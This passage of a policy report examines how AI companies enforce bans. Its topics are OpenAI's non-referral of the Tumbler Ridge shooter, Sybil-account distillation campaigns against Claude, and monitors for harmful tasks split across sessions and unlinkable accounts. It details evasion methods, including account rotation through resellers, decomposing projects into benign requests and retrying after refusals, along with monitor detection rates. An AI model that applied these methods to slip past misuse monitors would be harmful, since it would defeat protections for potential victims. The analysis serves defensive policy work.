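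OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* explains that users who delete their own account may be able to register again with the same email address after 30 days, while a different process applies to accounts OpenAI has deactivated. A banned user could try to avoid that process by registering with a second email address.

### Reporting users to the police

Referral to the police is OpenAI's most serious response to misuse. A user can't undo it by opening another account, and the police can visit a home, look for weapons or talk to the user's family, which OpenAI can't. A ban alone does not warn potential victims.

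CP24 reports that police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the attack and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. OpenAI's information would therefore have added to an existing record, and officers might have taken it more seriously than an isolated tip. But the earlier contacts had not prevented the attack, so it is uncertain whether one more report would have.

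Critics of mandatory reporting worry about its effects in cases other than Tumbler Ridge. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) calls automatic reports to the police "more complicated than it sounds". The number of users is part of the problem. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 450 planners and about 500,000 other people. If reviewers cleared 99 percent of the people wrongly flagged and none of the planners, the police would still receive about 5,000 mistaken reports, or about 11 for every correct one.

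A mistaken report to police can do much more damage than a mistaken ban, because OpenAI can eventually restore an account but can't undo a visit from armed officers. In *Account Deactivated*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, the company's support staff acknowledged that it had incorrectly deactivated some accounts because of a known issue. One user there said they had appealed and received an automated rejection. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, but it does not describe any way to contest a report to police, and the person reported may not know about it.

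People with violent thoughts they don't want to act on need help, and some may describe those thoughts to a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell a person. They may stop if they expect to be reported to the police. Some might talk to a doctor instead, and others to nobody. Wider reporting would also require staff to read more private conversations, and a government could later demand reports about things other than violence.

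These are good reasons not to send every flagged conversation to the police, but they are weaker in this user's case because trained staff had already read her conversations and considered whether to refer her. A referral in June 2025 would have required no additional monitoring. Lowering the threshold for everyone would do more harm, since reviewers would refer more people who were never going to hurt anybody.

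OpenAI has been adding milder ways to involve other people, which could help when calling the police would be excessive. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them if it detects signs of acute distress. In April 2026, it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. But the parental controls did not exist in June 2025, and a teenager could avoid them by secretly opening another, unlinked account.

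### Canada's response

Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa less than two weeks after the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). After the meeting, he said that "of course a failure" had occurred, according to Taylor's *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). O'Leary sent her letter two days later. At the ministers' request, she also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which would speed up a referral but not affect whether OpenAI makes one.

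OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) later said that the company had yet to match its commitments to the people most affected with meaningful action.

Canadian researchers Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urge the federal government to immediately bring consumer chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case exposes the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would stop a company from quietly raising its threshold, but if the law punished only missed threats, companies would have a strong incentive to report almost anyone.

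### The lawsuits

An injured girl's parents filed a civil suit in March 2026, and seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States in April. On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school did the same, including students, teachers and a principal. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued OpenAI later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

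OpenAI first argued in its motions that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

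On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

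The comparison with therapists has some force, because people also confide in ChatGPT and OpenAI may learn of a danger that nobody else knows about. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding what to do, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have to judge a stranger from their conversations. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, the company can still refer users to the police but will have no duty under California law to do so.

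On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the shooter's chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December. The release is to exclude conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out a proposal to seal them. The published logs should let people outside OpenAI judge how clear the warning signs were, although the withheld conversations may include some of the most important evidence.

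## Networks of false accounts used to copy Claude

In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies of using networks of false accounts, known as Sybil accounts, to copy Claude. The Tumbler Ridge shooter needed only one more account to get around her ban, but a company that wants to copy a language model needs thousands. It wants millions of answers, and a single account would attract attention long before the company had collected that many.

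The technique is called distillation. A developer sends a large set of tasks to one AI model, records the answers and trains another, usually weaker, model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model can save a company much of the time and money it would need to develop the same abilities itself. Anthropic's terms forbid this, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

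### Three companies and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

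The three companies reached Claude through resellers, which sell access in places where Anthropic doesn't. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The trade is not well hidden. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

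Resellers make it hard to penalize the right person. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A strike against such an account for one customer's conduct counts against all of them. Resellers also use login details stolen from legitimate companies, so a ban can penalize the victim of the theft.

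### Larger campaigns after the first bans

The September report names the same three companies as in February, along with Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Alibaba's campaign was the largest. Anthropic had told two US senators about it in a June letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The letter counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The September report counts over 151 million from May to July. The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added, but at least 122 million of the exchanges in the later count either took place after 5 June or were missing from the first count.

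Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to the second, so the ban barely interrupted its work.

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives a rough idea of how much the companies got out of each one.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
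| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |

The yields differ by a factor of 50. Moonshot's low figure could mean that Anthropic caught those accounts quickly, or that Moonshot spread its requests across many accounts to avoid notice. Zhipu's high figure suggests that some accounts could send hundreds of requests a day without losing access.

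Two of the cases show how little account bans can achieve alone. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it needed no accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and some sent confidential documents. Requests like these come from real people doing real work, so they should be harder to recognise than scripted ones.

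Reducing what each account can extract may work better than banning it. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking-related abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model that they considered less well protected.

There is weak evidence, from one anonymous source, that the defences have slowed the copying overall. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. The source, a person familiar with the matter, blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. American restrictions on computing power could now delay the same model further.

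### Responses and the quality of the evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu). Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quoted a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation common practice in the industry and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.

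In July, after American officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that expressly allows distillation, as VentureBeat points out, so an American company doesn't need a false identity to distil it.

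The ministry's point about evidence is stronger. Anthropic has published its conclusions but not the records behind them, so outsiders can't check who ran the accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip sales to China. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many people online had little sympathy for a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement has no bearing on whether the accounts were false, though it may make Anthropic look hypocritical.

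Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, five of which Anthropic had also accused, and says they copied GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well. This support is useful, but the document is carelessly written in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and another model. R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5, so the claim can't be true of the original R1.

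Anthropic has few good legal remedies. Copyright may not cover a model's answers, because American law requires a human author. Anthropic has a clearer claim under its terms of service, but it would have to enforce them against foreign companies hiding behind resellers. Governments can impose heavier penalties. By May, the White House had issued a memo on distillation and both houses of Congress were considering bills, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). But in June the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the blacklisting, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

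### Linking accounts to an organisation

Anthropic looks for signs that many accounts have one operator. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in matching patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and request metadata, which it traced to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Another sign was that large numbers of requests were near-copies aimed at the same few skills.

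Once Anthropic has linked the accounts, it tries to identify the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. It shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types resellers exploited most often.

The bans often come late. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, not just distillation. Like Cox, Anthropic earns money from rule-breakers for as long as it serves them, although unlike Cox it eventually acted against these customers.

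The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. More controversially, they suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the copied model learns less. This would avoid revealing to an operator which accounts the company has noticed. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal. By the Oversight Board's standards, that is worse than mistakenly banning a customer and notifying them.

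### Why free identities make newcomers suspect

Computer scientists took the term "Sybil attack" from a book about a woman with multiple personalities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, asked whether computers in a network without a central authority could ensure that each identity belonged to a different participant.

One method is to give every identity a task that uses up a resource such as computing time. Douceur showed that this only limits a cheat in proportion to their resources, so someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the cheat can reuse the same computers to create as many identities as they like. Having existing members vouch for new ones also fails if there are enough false members to vouch for each other. Douceur concluded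 that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are practically always possible.

An AI company can act as that authority because it decides who gets an account. But its certification is only as reliable as its ability to tell people apart. Most sign-up checks also have the weakness Douceur identified, since applicants pass them one at a time and one person can reuse the same resources to pass again.

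In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied how free identities harm honest people. They modelled a large community in which strangers meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. A cheat gains in a single meeting but gets a bad reputation. If people can change their names for free and everyone treats newcomers well, a cheat can start again under a new name after every meeting.

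When people can freely take new identities, cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers badly at first, because anyone who discards a bad name has to go through the same treatment again. This also harms every honest newcomer, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

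Anthropic already places a burden of this kind on newcomers. Since the release of Fable 5.1, it has not let new API accounts edit the earlier parts of a conversation in which Claude has reasoned about a problem, because distillers used such edits to expose the reasoning. This restriction also affects honest new developers. Some newcomers fare worse, and 袁 mentions a Claude user in China whose new account lasted one minute.

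### The cost of a banned account

How much a ban costs an operator depends on how many requests each account can make first. Suppose a company flags each violating request with probability *p*, independently of the others, and bans an account at its *k*-th flag. The first flag comes after 1/*p* requests on average, and so does each later one. An account therefore yields *k*/*p* requests on average. If a new account costs *c* dollars, each request costs

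*c* × *p* / *k*.

In an invented example, an account costs $2 and the company flags one in five violating requests. If the company bans accounts at the third flag, the operator gets 15 requests from each account, at about 13 cents each. Banning at the first flag reduces that to five requests, at 40 cents each.

If the company recognises 90 percent of the operator's new accounts at sign-up and refuses them, the operator needs ten attempts for each account that gets through. The cost per request then rises tenfold, to $1.33 with three flags and $4 with one. This assumes that a refused attempt costs as much as a successful one, which won't be true if the operator can reuse the same phone number or document.

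| | Ban at third flag | Ban at first flag |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per account | 15 | 5 |
| Cost per request | 13 cents | 40 cents |
| Cost per request if 90% are refused at sign-up | $1.33 | $4.00 |

Banning accounts at the first flag instead of the third triples the operator's costs, but it also bans more innocent customers. Suppose the company wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000. A customer who sends 1,000 requests has about an 8 percent chance of reaching three flags but a 63 percent chance of reaching one, so the stricter rule makes a wrongful ban of that customer about eight times as likely.

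Account linking can raise costs much more. If the company links all 100 accounts that the operator runs at once, they share one count and yield 15 requests in total instead of 1,500, so each request costs about $13. But the linking has to be nearly complete. If the company links only half the accounts, the other 50 still yield 15 requests each, and the cost per request only doubles, to 26 cents. Linking 90 of the 100 raises it to $1.21, almost as much as refusing 90 percent of the accounts at sign-up would.

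The real campaigns were far cheaper for their operators than these examples. Accounts averaged 670 exchanges each, so at an assumed price of $2 per account, an exchange cost 0.3 cents and all 24,000 accounts cost $48,000. Even at ten times that price, the total of $480,000 would be less than a tenth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training one of its models, a figure the American agencies consider misleadingly low. If Anthropic had banned each account at its third flag, it would have flagged an average of at most three of every 670 exchanges, or less than half a percent.

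Raising the price of accounts works best against misuse that needs a large number of answers. For a company that wants 100 million exchanges, an extra cent on each adds $1 million. A person who wants one set of instructions for a weapon will hardly care whether they pay 40 cents or $4, because the chance that the model answers at all matters much more to them.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

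A phone check is easy for most legitimate users, but it adds little to an operator's costs. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get a false account past a text-message check on hundreds of online services. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one, and nearly $5 with a Japanese one. These prices cover only the phone check, not the full cost of a working Claude account, but they suggest that a phone check alone would not raise the price of an account to $2 in most countries.

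Payment checks should raise operators' costs, and they help link accounts because accounts that share a card probably share an owner. But Anthropic reports that resellers use fake and stolen cards. When a card is stolen, the check mostly shifts the cost to the card's real owner. A payment requirement also shuts out people without cards.

Free access is especially open to abuse. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to language models so that other programs can use it. Of these, 93 percent were created in 2026. About a fifth of the projects' routes to a model could select or rotate between accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 35 restricted the use of multiple accounts or repeated claims to a free allowance, but this evidently didn't stop the projects. A service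 could require a payment card only for use above a small free allowance, though operators with thousands of accounts could still combine their allowances.

### Identity documents

Identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as reselling or use from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users the process, if the signs are reliable.

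The checks have already created a market for getting round them. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that Chinese sellers now look for real people to stand in as account holders and also offer synthetic documents. Still, 20,000 accounts become much harder to run if an operator has to find and pay a person for each one. No published price shows how much harder. The stand-ins also may not understand what they have put their name to.

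Identity checks considerably reduce legitimate users' privacy. People who ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce may not want the same company to hold a copy of their passport. If that copy is stolen, a passport is also harder to replace than a password. If the company or its contractor deletes the document after the check, a thief has less to steal, but the company needs some other record to recognise a banned person who comes back.

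People can also lose access because of their identity documents rather than their conduct. In October, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identities with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause, and it may have had other evidence about these accounts.

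Anthropic's rules restrict access by location and company ownership, not nationality. A policy that took effect on 12 November bars people and businesses in unsupported areas such as China from using Claude, as well as overseas companies controlled from those areas, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Some users said that Anthropic closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others kept access. A passport is poor evidence of where its holder lives, so a Russian in New Zealand should be able to prove residence with a document such as a lease or local bank statement before losing the account.

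### One credential per person

Friedman and Resnick suggested a way to avoid punishing newcomers without making everyone give up their anonymity. A trusted body would give each person one pseudonym that they could not replace. Nobody would know who was behind it, but a person with a bad record could not start again under a new name.

Proof-of-personhood credentials are a modern version of this idea. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe one design in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The holder can then use it to prove to an online service that they are a real person who hasn't already registered there. The service doesn't learn their name, and different services can't combine their records to track them. An AI company could permanently ban a credential's holder without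 knowing who they are.

This seems better than a passport check for keeping out banned individuals. But the company would depend on the issuer never giving anyone two credentials, and people without documents might be unable to get even one. A mistaken ban would also do more harm, because the person would have no second account to fall back on. Any company that adopted such credentials would need a much better appeals process than the ones users describe now.

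Credentials would be less effective against distillation. People could rent theirs out, as stand-ins already do with their passports, and a large technology company has thousands of employees who could each honestly obtain one. The credential also hides the holder's employer by design, so the service couldn't tell that 5,000 new customers all worked for Alibaba. It would still have to compare how the accounts behave to detect that.

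## Detecting harmful tasks split across sessions

The companies that copied Claude sent so many similar requests that Anthropic could recognise the pattern. Other harmful projects need only a few requests, each of which can look harmless. A company can't issue a strike until it recognises a violation, so a person can finish such a project without receiving one.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked language models for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do. Anthropic disclosed a more serious case in November 2025, an espionage campaign against thirty targets. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes how the attackers' software split the campaign into small tasks that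 looked like ordinary security work, and how Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Most safety monitors check one conversation at a time, while stateful monitoring checks each request together with earlier ones. *Magnet* (2026) argues that the main weakness of current misuse detection is the lack of memory between sessions. It recommends tracking what a user has got the model to produce over time instead of guessing the user's intent from any one request.

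### From single scores to a strike

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 handles each new request as follows:

1. A language model reads the conversation so far and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. Another program converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compares this with the average embedding of each existing group of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. A group can contain conversations from any number of accounts.
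3. Each group stores its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The monitor adds up a fixed number of the highest scores.
4. If the total passes a threshold, a language model reads the stored conversations together with the new one and decides whether to allow the request. One very suspicious request can also trigger this review.

Comparing a request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so about 99 percent of requests have almost no extra delay.

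In an invented example, a service refuses any single request that scores 0.7 or more. It also reviews a group of related requests when the group's five highest scores, ignoring any below 0.25, add up to at least 1.5. Five related requests arrive over two weeks.

| Request | Score | Refused on its own score? | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | No | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | No | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.40 | No | 1.05 |
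| 4 | 0.30 | No | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.35 | No | 1.70 |

The fifth request brings the total to 1.70 and triggers a review. If the reviewing model classifies the five requests as one harmful project, it refuses the fifth, but the user already has answers to the first four. The minimum score prevents heavy use alone from triggering a review. Someone who sent 200 requests scoring 0.02 each would reach 4.0 if the monitor added up every score, but their total stays at zero because each request falls below the minimum.

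The 2026 monitor only refuses requests, so a company that wanted to issue strikes would have to add that step. Anthropic's older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes something similar. The company tracks metrics on users who break its rules, and metrics that cross a threshold trigger automated action or human review.

I think the company should issue one strike for the whole project, and only after a person has read the requests together. A strike for each of the five requests could ban somebody over a single misunderstanding. But a confirmed project is more serious than one bad request, and the user has already received most of the help, so a suspension may be more appropriate than a warning. If the five requests came from five accounts, the company would also need evidence that one person runs them all, because otherwise it might penalise four strangers who happened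 to ask about the same subject.

Brown and colleagues tested the stateful monitor on simulated attacks hidden among ordinary conversations with coding and web agents. With 100 legitimate conversations for each harmful one, it detected 65.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47 percent of legitimate conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone detected 55 percent at the same false-positive rate. With ten legitimate conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor detected 81 to 87 percent of the attacks, at a false-positive rate of 2.4 to 3.1 percent.

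Memory clearly helps, but its advantage shrinks as legitimate traffic grows, and large services have far more legitimate traffic than this test did. At a million legitimate conversations a day, a wrongful refusal rate of 1.47 percent would affect 14,700 of them.

To its designers' surprise, the monitor also helped catch testers who disguised harmful requests as ordinary code review or debugging, because they reused variants of the same attempt after switching accounts. It could therefore help a company recognise some returning offenders by their methods.

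### Following one account over time

The 2025 benchmark assumes that the company can trace all of a person's requests to one account. To build it, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 questions about biology and cybersecurity and kept about 1 percent of them, including 50 on biology. They kept questions that a safety-trained model refused and weaker models usually got wrong, then broke these up to make the harmful requests. They made the legitimate requests by breaking up an older set of questions on similar subjects, which leading models almost always answer.

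The baseline was Llama Guard 3, a classifier that judged each request alone. Its AUC, the measure used in the Wikipedia study of ban evasion, was 0.60; guessing would score 0.5. Training the classifier on examples from the test raised its AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then built a defence that stores the 30 most suspicious requests from each user, however old they are. A language model reads them together when a new request arrives. If it classifies the user as harmful, the system denies all of that user's requests from then on, which amounts to a ban without a warning. The researchers tested this on simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests. When a small classifier read the requests, memory raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a larger model, Llama 3 70B, memory raised it from 0.71 to 0.86.

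As a rough calculation, suppose the scores of harmful and legitimate users follow bell curves of the same width, and the company accepts wrongly flagging 1 percent of legitimate users. A system with an AUC of 0.71 would then catch about 6 percent of harmful users, and one with an AUC of 0.86 would catch about 21 percent. If 100 users in 100,000 are harmful, the better system would catch about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 legitimate users. That might be good enough to choose accounts for a closer look, but it is much too inaccurate for automatic bans.

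Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify, because every legitimate user in this test asked about a sensitive subject. But the false-positive rate rose significantly when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

The defence also fails if the user spreads the project over several accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that changing accounts takes money and effort and may itself look unusual. That is true, but the account prices in the Claude campaigns suggest that the monetary cost is often small.

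### Grouping requests without knowing who sent them

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that does not use account information. It assumes the service receives a stream of anonymous requests, with those from one harmful project mixed in with everyone else's.

TwinGate makes two embeddings of each request. One represents its literal meaning. The other comes from a model trained to place requests with the same harmful aim close together, even when they concern different subjects. If a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same decision. This keeps it from blocking common harmless questions just because many people ask them. If there is no such match, TwinGate blocks the request when its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

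The researchers assembled 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of about 8,700 harmful projects and 250,000 legitimate ones. They tested TwinGate on projects that were not in its training data. It blocked at least one request in more than 76 percent of harmful projects and wrongly blocked less than 0.2 percent of legitimate requests. Two classifiers that evaluated each request separately detected far fewer harmful projects at a similar false-positive rate. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests detected a fairly high share of harmful projects but wrongly blocked more than 10 percent of legitimate requests.

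On a stricter part of the test, Sun and colleagues varied how many earlier requests had to match before the system blocked a new one.

| Earlier matches required | Harmful projects detected | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Waiting for more matches, much like waiting for more strikes, lets the misuser get more answers first, and many projects finish before the system has enough evidence. Even when TwinGate required only one match, the misusers it detected had already received between one and two answers on average.

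A block from TwinGate is still weak grounds for a strike. If TwinGate wrongly blocks 0.2 percent of requests and these errors are independent, someone who sends 500 legitimate requests has about a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. The system also doesn't identify who sent the earlier requests that matched, so a user might receive a strike largely because of strangers' requests.

### When identities cannot be linked

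In August 2026 some of the same researchers published a much more pessimistic paper. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask how well any monitor could do if a misuser's accounts can't be linked. Their mathematical limit rests on these assumptions:

- The service should allow each request when it stands alone, and no single answer completes the harmful project.
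- Other people ask for the same help for legitimate reasons and don't combine the answers into anything harmful.
- The misuser can use identities that the service can't connect, and combines the answers outside the service.
- Nothing the service sees reveals which of the matching requests is the misuser's.
- The service decides from requests, accounts and metadata such as timing. It has no independent evidence of who receives the answers.

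The defender is otherwise ideal. It remembers every request, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer could contribute to a harmful project.

If the misuser gets one attempt at each answer, the lowest success rate that this defender can force on them is

1 − *B* / *D*, or zero if *B* is larger than *D*.

*B* is the average number of legitimate requests the service is willing to block. For a single project, *D* is the smallest number of legitimate requests for any answer the project needs. Suppose a project needs three answers, and legitimate users make 10, 20 and 50 requests for them. Refusing everyone who asks for the first answer stops the project and blocks the fewest legitimate requests, so *D* is 10. If *B* is 5, the service can stop the project half the time.

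Retries make the defender's position worse. If everyone may try up to *R* times and the service blocks a share *β* of legitimate requests for these answers, the misuser's lowest success rate becomes

1 − *β* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*)), again with a minimum of zero.

Here *d* is the share of these legitimate requests, before any retries, that seek the answer requested least often. If *d* is 5 percent and the service blocks 1 percent of requests, the misuser succeeds 80 percent of the time with one attempt, 96 percent with five and 99 percent with sixteen. Legitimate users retry too, so with sixteen attempts the service must block a user sixteen times instead of once to withhold an answer, and it reaches its limit sooner.

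This result depends on counting blocked requests. If the service instead counts the people who never get their answer, the success rate stays at 80 percent no matter how many retries it allows. But retries also help misusers learn which requests get through. In simulations, learning from refusals raised the misuser's success rate from 47 to 99 percent. The service, meanwhile, can't tell from its refusals whether it stopped a misuser or a legitimate user.

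The fourth assumption is the most important. If legitimate users keep the same accounts and misusers always arrive under new ones, the service can be stricter with newcomers. If misusers get only one attempt, the ideal defender could then stop every project while blocking about 0.8 percent of the matching legitimate requests, compared with 17.5 percent if everyone arrives under a new account. Even this advantage shrank with retries, and under a 1 percent limit on blocked requests, misusers succeeded 37 percent of the time with two attempts and 92 percent with sixteen.

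Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks, using 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces of software. The test allowed a policy to block at most 1 percent of these requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. On types of task that were new to the defences, every policy within those limits let misusers succeed at least 99 percent of the time with one attempt and every time with two. A policy given exact information about what each request contributed could stop every harmful project, but only by blocking 22 to 25 percent of the matching legitimate requests.

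An adapted version of TwinGate also failed, blocking nothing at settings that respected both limits. This was partly because it read less than 5 percent of each request, but it did no better after the researchers fixed this. The more important difference is that the original TwinGate test drew its legitimate traffic mostly from general questions, while this one included thousands of legitimate users who wanted exactly what the misuser wanted.

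How discouraging this is for a real company depends on how many such people it serves, which nobody outside the company knows. When the test included few of them, one method held misusers to a 40 percent success rate on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84 percent by the fifth. The tasks were also synthetic, and the policies that relied on a language model used a small one. A better model would interpret the requests more accurately, but it still couldn't identify who was combining the answers.

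A hypothetical monitor with this information stopped every project without blocking any legitimate requests. This result strongly supports linking accounts and making new ones harder to create, as the identity checks and safety identifiers described in earlier sections are meant to do.

### The time a ban costs a misuser

A company may also want to know how much its bans add to its other safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical company and novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

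The company's safeguards include a few escalating sanctions. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension. If the requests continue, the company warns the user and then bans them. In serious enough cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The company also checks identities to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts.

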